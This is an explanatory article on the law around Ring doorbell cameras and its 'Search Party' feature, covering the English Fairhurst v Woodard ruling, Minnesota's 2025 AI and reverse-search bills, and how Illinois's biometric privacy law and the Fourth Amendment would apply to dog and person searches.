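UK data protection law exempts purely household activity, but a home camera that films beyond its owner's boundary can fall outside the exemption. The owner then has legal duties much like those of a business, including having a good reason to record and collecting no more than that reason requires. In 2021, Mary Fairhurst won a case in an English county court against her neighbor, Jon Woodard, whose Ring doorbell and other cameras recorded images and sound from around her home.

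The judge accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate reason for the cameras. She was fairly tolerant of the doorbell's video, which caught Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked past. But she ruled against a camera that covered the driveway, and against the sound recording, which reached much farther than Woodard needed. Liu and colleagues put the audio's range at up to 20 meters. Fairhurst also won a harassment claim because Woodard had misled and intimidated her about the cameras.

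Liu and colleagues call the case an important precedent, but county court rulings do not bind other British courts. The decision didn't ban doorbell cameras, but it mainly shows that British owners may have to justify how far away each camera records video and sound, whereas American owners usually don't have to.

Liu and colleagues found that Ring's European terms make the camera's owner the "data controller," the party that decides why and how to use personal data, while Ring only processes it on the owner's behalf. That division makes sense when an owner checks who rang the bell, but less sense when Search Party looks for a lost dog, because Ring designed the search and decides which cameras to include. A British regulator could reasonably conclude that Ring is at least partly responsible for any personal data in the footage it searches.

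### What did legislators do after the advertisement?

The best-documented state proposals are the five Minnesota bills from 2025 that *The “Search Party” Backfire* links to the ad. Four have little to do with cameras and instead cover children's use of AI chatbots (SF 1857), health insurers' use of AI (SF 1856), prices set by algorithms (SF 3098) and telling customers when they are talking to an AI (SF 1886).

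The fifth, SF 1120, would ban "reverse" searches, in which the government makes a technology company identify every device in an area or everyone who searched for a particular term. The ban would apply even with a warrant, which goes further than *Chatrie*. People could sue for $1,000 per violation. But the bill would not stop Ring from searching its own customers' clips for a dog, or owners from giving video to police.

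Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, a state police agency, opposed SF 1120, warning of "extensive negative consequences" for solving complex crimes. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones.

The five bills were still before the legislature in the spring of 2026. Minnesota's two-year legislative cycle ended that May, so sponsors would have to reintroduce any unpassed bills in 2027.

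According to the law journal post, Minnesota has no law preventing private companies from sharing residential video with third parties or the government. The post leaves out federal law, which already restricts when a company can give the government the contents of stored communications. The law is less restrictive about sharing with private parties and about what owners do with their own clips.

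Officials in other states, including Texas and Florida in August, acted against license plate readers more than doorbell cameras. In Congress, Markey and Krishnamoorthi responded to the ad with letters. The United States still has no general federal law requiring consent for face recognition, which helps explain why the claims against Ring rest on state law.

### A dog search that scans a passer-by

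Suppose a beagle escapes in Illinois. A Ring camera two streets away has recorded a woman walking her own beagle, and Search Party compares her dog with the missing one.

The camera's owner broke no law by filming the sidewalk. If Ring is right that the software does not process human biometrics, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) does not apply to the search, because a dog's markings are not biometric data under that law. The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply either, since the police are not involved in the search.

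The woman has no right to know about the comparison and almost certainly no claim against anyone. The same would be true if Ring mistook her beagle for the missing one and the camera's owner posted the clip on Neighbors. The clip would show her face and route to people nearby, but the camera filmed her in public.

In England, a person recorded by a neighbor's camera could ask for a copy of the video and object to its use. Whoever was responsible for the video would need a legal reason for including that person in the search, and finding a lost dog might well be enough.

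### The same search aimed at a person

If Ring built a search that let someone find the woman herself by face, BIPA would require Ring to notify everyone who passed the cameras and get their consent before scanning their faces, which is impossible in practice.

If the search scanned 1,000 people without consent, BIPA damages would be $1 million for negligent violations and $5 million for reckless or intentional ones. In a state without such a law, they would have to rely on general claims like those in the Familiar Faces lawsuit.

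Searching for a woman by her red coat and blue backpack would carry much less legal risk for Ring than a search by face. The biometric laws in Illinois and Texas list specific identifiers, including fingerprints, voiceprints and face geometry, but not clothing or general build. Ring could probably add clothing searches most easily, and these laws are least likely to cover them. If an abusive former partner used one to find her, stalking laws could apply to him, but they would not clearly require Ring to check who he was.

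A detective looking for a suspect could publish her description in a Community Request, which probably needs no warrant because owners choose whether to share video. If the detective instead made Ring search every camera in the area, Ring would be acting for the government, and the suspect's lawyers would have a good argument under *Chatrie* that the Fourth Amendment applied. Even if the detective had a warrant, they could object that police had no reason to suspect the vast majority of people whose video Ring searched. *Chatrie* left that question open for phones, and courts have not settled it for doorbells.
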